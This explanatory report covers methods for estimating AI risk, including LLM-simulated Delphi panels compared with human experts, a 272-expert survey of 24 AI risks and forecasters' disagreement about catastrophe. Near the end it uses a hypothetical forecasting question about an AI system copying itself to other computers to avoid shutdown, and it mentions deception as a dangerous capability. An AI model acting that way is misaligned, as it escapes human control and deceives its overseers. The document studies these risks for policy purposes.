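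In two of those eight models, current AI seemed to *reduce* the expected harm. One covers espionage by leading states and the other ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts did give a reason, which was that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. To turn a range into an average, the researchers use a distribution with a mean of

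(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lower limit, m the most likely value and b the upper limit. Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 0 to 100, with 10 as the most likely value. Its mean is about 23. If a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives limits of 8 and 20, the mean falls to about 13. The best guess has gone up by a fifth, and the average has gone down by almost half, only because the range is narrower.

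Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from any of their models to make decisions. A result showing that AI makes espionage less damaging may reflect lower best guesses or only different ranges, so it is worth checking which.

### Testing language models as panelists

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly by running a full Delphi process with language models as both the experts and the facilitator. They mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Fritz also worked on the cyber risk models.

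They started with quantities whose true values they knew. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a benchmark, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other agents' results, and asked the panel to estimate the hidden rate. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Using the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
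| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels did much better than the simple average. The models' errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the success rates without context, so the panels were not just recalling published results.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true values on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The good results therefore depended on what the models knew about the agents. We would expect a negative correlation from someone who just estimates the average of the other scores. If three agents score 10%, 20% and 30%, that average is 25% when the lowest score is missing and 15% when the highest is missing.

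The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true value fell within a simulated expert's plausible range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see. Estimates of future AI risk face the same difficulty because they concern systems more capable than any that exist.

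### Comparing simulated and human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In an earlier study by Murray's group, two human panels estimated the probability that criminals with AI could develop a certain type of malware. The two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8.

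For the ransomware model, the choice of language model mattered far more. With AI at the highest level of ability, the median estimate was 30 criminal groups for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude. Both language models mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, so their written reasons don't explain why one number was more than six times the other. An analyst's conclusion about how closely language models agree with experts could therefore have depended on which one they used.

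The third study was about sea levels. On the high-warming path, 14 human experts gave a median estimate of 120 mm for the rise from melting ice sheets by 2050, while both language models estimated about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

A group process can make an answer worse, as happened with the ransom estimates. Both language models at first put the average payment far below the $550,000 baseline, because four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay and so started from $165,000. The worksheet was ambiguous, but the human experts all took it to mean the amount paid by victims who do pay. One simulated expert in the Claude panel correctly read it the same way and answered $575,000. After the facilitator reported an average of $254,000, that expert decided its answer was an outlier and cut it to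 $275,000.

When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. This suggests that simulated panels are useful for finding confusing questions before human experts spend weeks answering them. Running the GPT-5.1 panel through the whole ransomware study cost about $11 and took 11 minutes.

Five simulated experts, however, are less independent than five people. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personalities on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. Estimates from the same personality on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Close agreement within a simulated panel is therefore a poor measure of how certain the answer is. An analyst would learn more by running several language models and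 comparing their estimates.

When a language model simulates a panel of experts, agreement with human experts doesn't prove that its estimate is accurate. Language models learn from the reports and articles that experts write and read, so the two can share the same mistakes. If both rely on a security company's inflated count of ransomware groups, they will agree on an estimate that is too high. Success at estimating benchmark scores is also limited evidence, because those scores have a known answer and many similar cases to compare, while nobody knows how many criminal groups would use an AI that doesn't exist yet.

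### A Delphi study of 272 experts

The cyber study examined one type of attack in depth with nine people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. Of these experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The levels covered many types of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" went up to a million deaths, and anything above that was catastrophic. The severe level covered about four orders of magnitude, so it included both 200 deaths and 900,000.

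The experts answered for each of two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations keep their existing practices and take no further measures against AI risks. In the other, they adopt pragmatic safeguards.

With business as usual, two risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities and 16.6% from competition. Risks with the same average severity can have different chances of catastrophe because the same average can come from different spreads of probability. For example, a risk that is certain to cause level 4 harm has the same average as one with equal chances of level 3 and level 5.

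Safeguards lowered the estimates, but the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. They gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance.

These probabilities can't be added up, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps terrorists make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability, a weapons risk, or both. With business as usual, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. If the 18 risks that the experts put at 10% or more were independent, and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the overall chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The separate estimates are compatible with both figures, so a government that wants to know the total risk would have to ask the experts about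 it directly.

The researchers describe the results as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10%. The forecasts can be checked by the end of 2030. It will be clear whether a million people have died, but experts may still disagree about how much AI contributed.

Three rounds of feedback can help when experts have misunderstood a definition, but they can't add a type of harm that the scale lacks. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the scale's types of harm covered, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to do this, not a judgment of the risk's importance.

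When people drop out of a Delphi study, those who remain can also seem to agree more. Suppose ten experts give estimates from 1% to 60%, and the three with the highest estimates drop out after the first round. The range will shrink even if nobody changes their mind. To measure how far opinions moved, an analyst should compare the first and last answers of the same people, which in this study means the 214 who finished.

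### When discussion does not bring people together

After team discussion and cash rewards for persuasion in the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was still 0.38% and the domain experts' was 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. In this project, mentioned earlier, 11 sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 near 0.1% and 11 concerned participants put it near 25%. The gap was much wider than in the XPT because the institute had chosen people who disagreed, so it doesn't mean that opinion had become more divided. After long discussion, the two groups had moved only slightly closer.

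The participants expected even their best question about events before 2030 to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the question is whether, before 2030, an AI system will copy itself to other computers and avoid attempts to shut it down. A concerned participant puts the chance at 20%, and a sceptic at 1%. The sceptic would raise his estimate of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 5% if this happened, and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. Given the concerned participant's 20%, the sceptic's expected estimate after 2030 is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.05%, or about 1%.

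Her own estimate will change too, but she can't expect it to go up or down on average, because if she did, she should change it now. She therefore expects the gap to shrink from 24.9 percentage points to about 24. The sceptic's possible move from 0.1% to 5% hardly affects the expected gap because even she thinks it probably won't happen.

Such questions can still be useful even though their expected effect is small. If the AI did copy itself, the sceptic's estimate would rise 50-fold, and a government might reasonably change its policy. But the search suggests that most of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030, or about how likely a catastrophe seemed before anyone considered the latest evidence. More discussion of current AI systems is unlikely to settle either one.

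The ransomware panel's disagreement is easier to resolve. If technical skill is the main barrier to starting a ransomware group, the number of new groups should rise as AI gets better at hacking, but it should rise much less if reputation and contacts matter more. Investigators could check this within a few years by counting new groups, although they would miss any that nobody has identified.
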